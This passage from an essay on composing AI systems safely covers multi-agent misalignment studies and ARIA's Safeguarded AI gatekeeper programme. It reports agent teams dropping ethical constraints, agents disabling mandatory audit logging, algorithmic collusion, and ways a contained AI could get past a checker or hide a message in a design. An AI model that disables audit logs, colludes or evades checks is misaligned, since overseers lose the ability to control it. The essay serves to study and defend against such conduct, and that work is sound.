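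In an example adapted from one of theirs, three agents decide whether to join a risky plan, and each joins once enough of the others have. When two sets of rules are combined, each agent follows whichever of its two rules makes it join more easily. The veil hides everything except which agents end up joining.

| | Agent 1 joins | Agent 2 joins | Agent 3 joins | Who ends up joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
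| First rules | Never | Never | After one other | Nobody |
| Second rules | At once | After two others | Never | Agent 1 |
| Both combined | At once | After two others | After one other | All three |

An observer who recorded the rules as well as the outcomes could explain everything in the last row. Adam and Dahleh therefore attribute generative effects to what someone chooses to observe rather than to the system itself.

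The inequality alone only names a failure, since checking it requires combining the systems first. Adam and Dahleh go further by working out what else each part would have to report. Take five points, a to e. One network links a to b and c to d, and another links b to c and d to e. Neither has a path from a to e. Their method treats the points as vectors, sets linked points equal to each other, and sets the two endpoints, a and e, to zero:

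First network: b = 0 and c = d
Second network: d = 0 and b = c

Combining the networks creates a path from a to e exactly when some combination of points is zero in both networks, and not just because of what the networks share. Here b − c + d is such a combination, because b is zero and c cancels d in the first network, while d is zero and b cancels c in the second. If the first network loses its link from c to d, no such combination exists, and the joined network has no path from a to e.

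This is a prediction because each network's equations can be worked out separately. Adam and Dahleh note that such reports can often leave out much of the system but sometimes must include nearly everything the veil hides. For a language model, the report might have to cover the model's response to every message other agents could send. The theory doesn't provide a short summary of those responses, so for groups of language models it mostly describes the problem without solving it.

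### Experiments with groups of language models

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents built on the same model and given the same tasks. In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for situations in which American regulators had taken enforcement action against real companies. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles and software to choose treatments for intensive-care patients. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better than the single agents but followed the developer's published principles less closely.

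The single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the teams' proposals, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when refusals were excluded. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored the single agents' proposals higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for the teams', on a scale from 0 to 1.

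The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers split the work into narrow tasks, and ethical constraints that nobody wrote into a task tended to disappear. Second, agents that raised concerns by email had little effect because their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though it had itself written a more balanced algorithm.

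With a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 for the proposals and from 0.154 to 0.007 for the treatment task. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved, but the gap between them stayed at 0.142. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues conclude only that "alignment does not compose by default." All the models date from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

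In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) looked for the messages responsible for a group's misconduct. Agents exchanged maintenance and test reports, then configured a software system under a rule that audit logging must stay on. They turned logging off in 503 of 2,400 decisions, at a rate of 40% when they had incentives to do so and 13% under neutral conditions. In a second task, approving requests, none of 1,800 decisions broke the rule.

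Let h(S) be the deciding model's support for an action when it sees only the messages in S, and let M be the full set of messages. Chidichimo measures how necessary and how sufficient a message i is by

Necessity: h(M) − h(M without i)
Sufficiency: h({i}) − h(∅)

Two messages that make the same case can each be sufficient for a violation without either being necessary, so deleting them one at a time would identify neither as a cause. Of the 485 violations suitable for analysis, 61% were redundant in this way. In those cases, deleting the single most necessary message still left violations in 93% of reruns. Across all 485, deleting the groups of messages that the method selected cut the violation rate from 98% to 9%. The method finds the information that supports any action, good or bad. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to identify impostors, deleting the selected information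 cut correct votes against an impostor from 92% to 54%.

Other studies examine how opinions spread among agents. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B tended towards one opinion when they started evenly split, but adopted the opposite one if enough agents held it at the start. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B did not do this on the same topic. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) compared groups with a mathematical model in which each agent has a fixed bias. Of the language models tested, Phi came closest to the mathematical model's predictions, but its groups still differed strongly from them on five of eleven word pairs. The agents adjusted to what they remembered of earlier rounds, so their initial biases were not enough to predict the group's choice.

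Safety instructions can also increase harmful behaviour in a group of agents. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages, in which the instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese for a Llama model.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of the studies it cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Teamwork may only expose flaws that each model already had, and the improvement with Opus 4.5 gives this view some support. Even so, someone who had tested Opus 4.1 only on its own would have overestimated how well a team of its copies would behave.

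### Can an aligned whole have misaligned parts?

In Demski and Garrabrant's example of subsystem alignment, a money-making sub-agent may ruin its project. But a system can also work well because its parts have conflicting goals. In a competitive market, for example, each firm wants high prices, but rivalry keeps them down. Hammond and colleagues point out that several proposals for making AI safe, including some forms of oversight, similarly rely on AI systems not cooperating with one another.

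Such arrangements fail if the parts collude. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. They note that algorithms can learn to collude because it is profitable, even if no one intends it.

They can also fail if one part becomes much stronger than another. Suppose the money-making sub-agent can only propose plans, and a checker independently catches each ruinous plan 99% of the time. If the sub-agent submits 100 ruinous plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The project is safe only while the sub-agent makes few attempts or the checker improves to keep up.

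An assume-guarantee certificate protects more firmly because it restricts what a part does, whatever the part wants. If the sub-agent provably cannot spend more than its budget, the project doesn't depend on it caring about anything except money. But someone has to identify the part and define its interface. If a sub-agent has arisen by accident, the designer may see only a single trained component. A certificate for that whole component would still constrain the sub-agent inside it, but an analysis of the component's known parts could miss the sub-agent.

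### What a richer interface would have to carry

In principle, richer interfaces can always restore compositionality. If each part's interface exposes everything about that part, Adam and Dahleh's veil hides nothing and there are no generative effects. The practical question is how little the interfaces can expose while still preserving compositionality, and the ten agents at the well provide a simple test.

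Information alone does not stop agents from harming one another. An agent that learns that drawing an extra unit lowers the other users' total payoff by 9 still gains 4 by drawing it. A planner who knows all the payoffs can work out that nobody should draw the unit, but the agents also need a reason to obey. Shen and colleagues' consulting teams had a similar problem, since agents could email their concerns but nothing made the others act on them.

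A cap on use would work and would compose like the limit on the valve's flow. But it would also block a user who gained 12 from the unit, even though that use would benefit the group by 2.

Charging agents for each extra unit can separate these cases. Any charge above 4 stops an agent whose user gains 5, but the right charge is 9, the loss to the other users. With a charge of 5, an agent whose user gains 8 would still draw the unit, for a net benefit of 8 − 1 − 5 = 2, while the group would lose 2.

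If the money goes to the other nine users, 1 to each, it exactly compensates them. Writing vᵢ for what user i gains from an extra unit, the payoff becomes

uᵢ = (vᵢ − 10)xᵢ

No user's payoff now depends on another agent's choice. Each agent draws the unit if its user gains more than 10, which is exactly when the group benefits. Ten agents that each serve their own user therefore also maximise the total payoff. The interface needs two new signals, a charge and a payment, and both depend on a reliable record of who used what.

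The result also depends on who is included. If each unit drawn causes a loss of 6 to someone outside the group, an agent whose user gains 12 from a unit will still draw it. The group gains 2, but including the outsider gives a net loss of 4. The charge would have to rise to 15 to cover the outsider's loss.

Some person or agent also has to keep the record and collect the charge, and needs a reason to do it honestly. When the farmers in Frey and colleagues' irrigation model take turns as monitor, the monitor gets in return the use of a fourth field at the end of the canal, which gets enough water only if everyone upstream has followed the rules.

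## The theory work in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In February 2025 Baez called Safeguarded AI the most important programme linking AI and category theory. ARIA had given it £59 million and put David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, in charge. The programme funds several of the people who developed the double operadic theory of systems and the composable certificates. It was originally meant to get useful work from AI systems that nobody has good reason to trust.

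### The gatekeeper

Under the 2024 plan, people would keep a powerful AI system in a closed environment and ask it to design something narrow, such as a controller for a power grid. A "gatekeeper" would let the design out only if it came with a safety proof that passed a check. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) quotes Dalrymple as aiming at a middle period, when AI systems are too dangerous to release but people can still contain them if they try. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 podcast interview, Dalrymple compares such systems to uranium, which is dangerous but can do useful work inside a containment vessel.

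The plan needs three things, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for theory proposals, describes:

- A world model is a formal description of the part of the world that matters for the task, including what the AI system can observe and do.
- A specification states which outcomes count as harmful and how much risk of them society will accept.
- A proof certificate is an argument, quick for a program to check, that the controller meets the specification when it acts in the world model.

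Experts rarely know exact probabilities, so the world model is a class of probabilistic models, and the proof has to hold for every model in the class. For example, an outdoor water tank might overflow only if heavy rain falls on a day when its backup pump fails. Experts might put the daily chance of heavy rain between 1% and 3% and the chance of pump failure between 1% and 2%, while the specification allows an overflow on at most 0.1% of days. If every model in the class treats the two events as independent, the worst case is 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06%, and the tank meets the specification. If the experts also think to include models in which storms knock out the pump, the chance of an overflow could be as high as 2%, and the tank fails.

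The call's most ambitious goal was a composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A worldwide network of "safeguarding" AI systems would use it to keep all other AI systems, and one another, within the agreed level of risk. This would work only if governments and companies agreed to deploy powerful AI through gatekeepers. The programme hoped that successful demonstrations would help persuade them.

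### Why category theory

A world model for a power grid might need differential equations for the currents, a Markov process for the weather and a program for the control software. Engineers have languages for each of these, and others for "digital twins", which are software replicas of physical systems. Dalrymple (2024), in *Programme Discussion Report*, judges the digital-twin languages inadequate for expressing probabilistic models and tracking changes to them, let alone for proofs about neural controllers. He hoped that categorical rules for composing systems would do for such models what Edgar Codd's 1970 algebra of relations did for databases, which was to give programmers one small set of operations for combining tables of any kind. The query language SQL grew out of Codd's algebra.

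In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis of May 2026, Ammann argues that building in any single modelling language would limit the tools from the start. Petri nets, circuits, string diagrams and the syntax trees of programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one mathematical language could express them all. Composition should also make changes easier to verify. Under the 2024 call, a small change to a component should require only a small change to the proof, as when an engineer replaces the tank's valve without rechecking the tank.

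At a workshop in Birmingham in March 2024, participants converged on using one double category for systems and another for specifications, with proofs as maps that relate the two. But the organisers had aimed to invite a group centred on applied category theory, so the participants' agreement is weak evidence that the approach is better than the alternatives. The call that followed was also open to other approaches.

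### What the theory call asked for

ARIA began with theory because most of the plan depended on it. In its April 2024 call for proposals, ARIA asked for languages that can express Petri nets, differential equations, Markov processes, open games and many other kinds of system, and that can combine chance with nondeterminism in one model. Models should compose by switching between modes, by running side by side and matching on a shared boundary, or by feeding one system's output into another. A user should be able to prove that one model simulates another exactly or approximates it to within a stated distance. The languages should also handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box.

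This work was meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages, with one lead author. Each team proposed its own criteria for success, such as proving three stated properties of a construction, and ARIA set no numerical targets for individual teams. Twice a year, the teams were asked to assess one another in a confidential survey.

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards and ended up with 22 projects. Some, such as Mirco Giacobbe's project to develop certificates for systems that involve chance, have little to do with category theory. The main categorical projects are below, with their aims as ARIA describes them and their status in August 2026.

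| Lead | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | Extend double-categorical systems theory to the verification of safety | Active |
| Matteo Capucci, independent | A logic of specifications guided by the same theory | Active |
| Sam Staton, University of Oxford | Bounds on probabilities, stochastic systems and version control | Active |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic, Tallinn University of Technology | Petri nets that switch between modes | Active |
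| Pawel Sobocinski, Tallinn University of Technology | String diagrams that combine probability with first-order logic | Active |
| Fabio Zanasi, University College London | Complete rules for string diagrams of probabilistic processes | Closed |
| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | A language for programming directly with categorical constructions | Closed |

ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory work and estimated £1.9 million for the second, together about 9% of the programme's £59 million budget. The first year's money would average about £159,000 for each of the 22 projects. By comparison, ARIA offered £18 million for machine learning and, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*, £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interface. These are planned figures, and actual spending may differ.

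### The change of plan

The £18 million for machine learning was to go to one non-profit organisation, which would train AI systems to write world models and search for proofs. ARIA had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, but Dalrymple cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the needed skills anyway. He had also already concluded that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The money moved to tooling, which includes the theory as well as the platform, the user interface and work on governance.

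The theory work narrowed at about the same time. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, Baez reported that all but a few theory teams had been "cut off from the main project" and could now work on whatever they liked. The three remaining parts were a software core for programming with categories, the double operadic theory of systems, and some example applications. Myers had previously been expected to integrate all the teams' formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job.

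Baez is not part of the programme and apologised in advance for any errors. ARIA still listed 15 of the 22 projects as active the following August, but this is compatible with his account, since a team can keep its funding without contributing to the core. ARIA had also announced in its 2024 call that a second phase would concentrate on one cohesive solution, so some narrowing was always likely.

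The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses. According to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, these projects will run to completion, but ARIA dropped a planned second call for physical applications such as energy networks. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI systems openly available, and now considers that assumption false. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, became director.

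In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann drops the political part of the original plan, writing that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient. It will build tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs with proofs attached, starting with cybersecurity.

Dalrymple goes further and considers such an agreement no longer feasible. He thinks a Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on foreign chip-making machines makes a mutual slowdown irrational, whether or not the effort succeeds. In 2022 he expected the research to take five to ten years, but he also now says it would have had to be ready already to prevent the deployment of dangerous superintelligence.

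If every developer of powerful AI had to pass a gatekeeper, they would all need some language for world models. Without that requirement, engineers will adopt the categorical language only if they find it more useful than the tools they already have.

### What has appeared so far

The theorists have published substantial papers, including work on the basic framework for systems in 2025, and on clocks for stochastic machines and rules for composing Lyapunov functions in 2026. The results are uneven when measured against the 2024 call.

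| Aim in 2024 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many kinds of system in one framework | Published for Moore machines, Markov decision processes and differential equations, among others |
| Chance combined with nondeterminism | Clocks for such systems, and so their behaviour over time, still conjectural |
| Certificates that compose | Proved for "always safe" properties and one kind of stability |
| Software that checks certificates | At an early stage in July |
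| Large neural networks not treated as black boxes | Still a goal in the May thesis |
| One definition of all the languages | Planned for September |

Baez said that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write the last item, the 300-page account. Dalrymple said in July that it would come out in September and run to hundreds of pages. In late September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still called a dissertation-length definition the "intended output". That wording dates from 2024 and ARIA may not have updated it, so it is unclear whether the document has appeared.

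People can already build models in CatColab, which the Topos Institute demonstrated at a programme meeting in Bristol in August 2025. The software for certified world models is much less advanced. Dalrymple said in July that there was nothing yet to "go and play with", and that he expected useful tools at the end of 2027, when the programme ends. Programmers had begun writing Kolm, a database that checks proofs while many AI agents build them together. They plan to let it exchange proofs with Lean.

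ARIA gives the most prominence to an application in medicine supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA does not report any certified controller running a supply chain.

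Most of the new activity is in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, about four times the planned budget for theory. Ammann argues in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that formal proof can rule out whole classes of bugs but has been extremely labour-intensive. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI could reduce that labour. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of over 12,000 tasks, in which existing models wrote code that passed verification 82% of the time in one proof language but only 27% of the time in another. The funded teams work in eight-week sprints, and after each sprint an independent group attacks what they have built.

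Research outside the programme already provides strong evidence that this can work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. ARIA's teams will have to improve on that to show that their funding made a difference.

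Success in cybersecurity would not by itself show that the category theory is useful. Ammann invites the teams to use whatever AI and tools they can find, so they could verify an operating system in an existing proof language without using the double operadic theory. A project would really test the theory if it had to combine different kinds of model, such as models of a control program, a physical process and uncertain weather. ARIA expects to reach such systems later, but it has cancelled the call that would have funded more of them.

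### Baez's reservations and Capucci's reply

Baez decided not to join the programme, although his mathematics contributed to it. His methods for joining open systems together, which his colleagues use to model epidemics, helped to inspire the double operadic theory. He is glad that category theorists are working on safeguards, which he thinks is safer on average than working on AI capabilities. But they could also stay out of AI, and he worries that people can use such flexible mathematics for purposes its developers never intended. He says he is torn between steering powerful mathematics towards good uses and avoiding it altogether. Developing it without worrying about the consequences seems to him like evading responsibility.

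Capucci, who leads one of the funded projects, replied that "we are doing next-gen control theory". The aim is to use machine learning to run safety-critical processes that are now inefficient. One example is balancing an electricity grid, which human experts mostly do and which matters for the shift to cleaner energy. The category theorists are contributing a toolkit for modelling and verification. Capucci says that much of it consists of existing methods and that the new part is using them all at once. Capucci concedes that work this abstract cannot rule out harmful applications, but thinks that withdrawing from the world would waste the resources society has given mathematicians. In Capucci's view, they should instead promote good applications and be politically active.

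Capucci's description fits the published theorems well, because they concern machines with known states, inputs and update rules. Baez's worry remains, however, and Dalrymple's plans for the tools are an example. He expects AI companies to train their next models on the programme's open-source tools, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of test cases. He thinks both sides would benefit, because the models would get better at using the tools. The training would also make the models more capable in general if skill at formal reasoning carries over to other tasks.

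### Whether it is alignment research

Baez has said that the programme is not exactly about alignment, and the original plan supports this. A gatekeeper checks only what an AI system produces, so nobody needs to know the system's goals. A commenter on Baez's post objected that neural networks can be deceptive and that filtering their output is not enough without a theory of what happens inside them. Baez replied that Dalrymple is designing the box and leaving open what is in it.

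A sound proof is valid even if its author is dishonest, but a specification may still allow something harmful. Suppose someone asks a contained AI system for a mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, and the system could choose one with a hidden message engraved on it. Dalrymple would add perhaps 50 further criteria as tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible surface, until the system could prove that exactly one design was best. The system could then only give that answer or withhold it. He estimates that tasks of this kind generate between 5% and 12% of GDP, so the method would not cover most of what people want from AI.

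The revised programme depends more on alignment than the original did. Ammann writes that AI agents should be useful without blind trust, but that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of her open questions is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Dalrymple now expects many aligned AI systems to exist alongside rogue ones, and thinks the aligned systems could use the tools to prove things to one another and organise a defence. His optimism rests largely on his own conversations with successive models, and he says he cannot pass this evidence on to others.

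Of the funded theory projects, Vanessa Kosoy's was the closest to agent foundations. It studied learning from hypotheses that only partly describe the world, and so addressed one difficulty for an embedded agent, which is that its hypotheses do not include the true world. ARIA lists the project as closed, which may only mean that it ended as planned, since the first awards were to finish by September 2025.

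### Whether anyone can specify the world

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple in July, objected that if nobody is sure an AI system's action is safe, a proof about a world model may only move that uncertainty into the model. He also did not see how proofs about small components could add up to safety for society.

Dalrymple answers the first objection by arguing that science already has good models of the systems that matter most. The laws behind power grids, aircraft and drug manufacturing are short compared with the designs that rely on them, and they have held across a far wider range of conditions than infrastructure operates in. Thousands of scientists, with help from AI, could check the assumptions even if no human could follow the proofs. The model would support proofs of statements such as "the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", partly through assume-guarantee reasoning,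 and would not have to predict the future in detail.

Neural networks could help with the calculations by proposing solutions. An equation of fluid flow may be very hard to solve, but easy to check for how nearly a proposed solution satisfies it. But that check alone does not show that the solution is accurate. For example, if x changes at the rate 10x and starts at 0, it stays at 0 forever. A proposed solution that starts at 0 and changes at the rate 10x + 0.001 violates the equation by only 0.001 at every moment, but it reaches about 2.2 after one unit of time. A proof of accuracy would also have to show a limit on how fast such errors grow.

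In response to the second objection, Dalrymple proposes to verify narrow defences instead of society as a whole. For example, a factory could come with a proof that its robots can make only protective masks, and many such factories would make a pandemic less dangerous. This avoids the need to prove that a particular genetic sequence is harmless. But society would still need to know which defences to build and whether they were enough, which the proof about the factory does not show.

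Ammann is more cautious about specifications. In her letter she writes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". In her thesis she argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, people should focus on checking specifications, and she plans software that would show them hidden assumptions and surprising edge cases. Another part of the programme studies how groups with different interests can agree on acceptable risks.

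The thesis also proposes to keep checking the world model after deployment. A monitor would compare new observations with the model and raise an alarm if they disagreed. In the tank example, it could detect that the water was rising faster than the valve's flow allowed, even if nobody had thought of rain. A backup controller could then take over, provided someone had proved it safe under the new conditions and the alarm came early enough.

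Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because people designed the systems being modelled. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of the machine it runs on, although attackers can exploit physical effects that those rules leave out. Epidemics and national economies are much harder to model because experts disagree about what causes what. For such models the thesis suggests verifying consistency instead of correctness, which could expose a contradiction between two assumptions but could not show that either was true.
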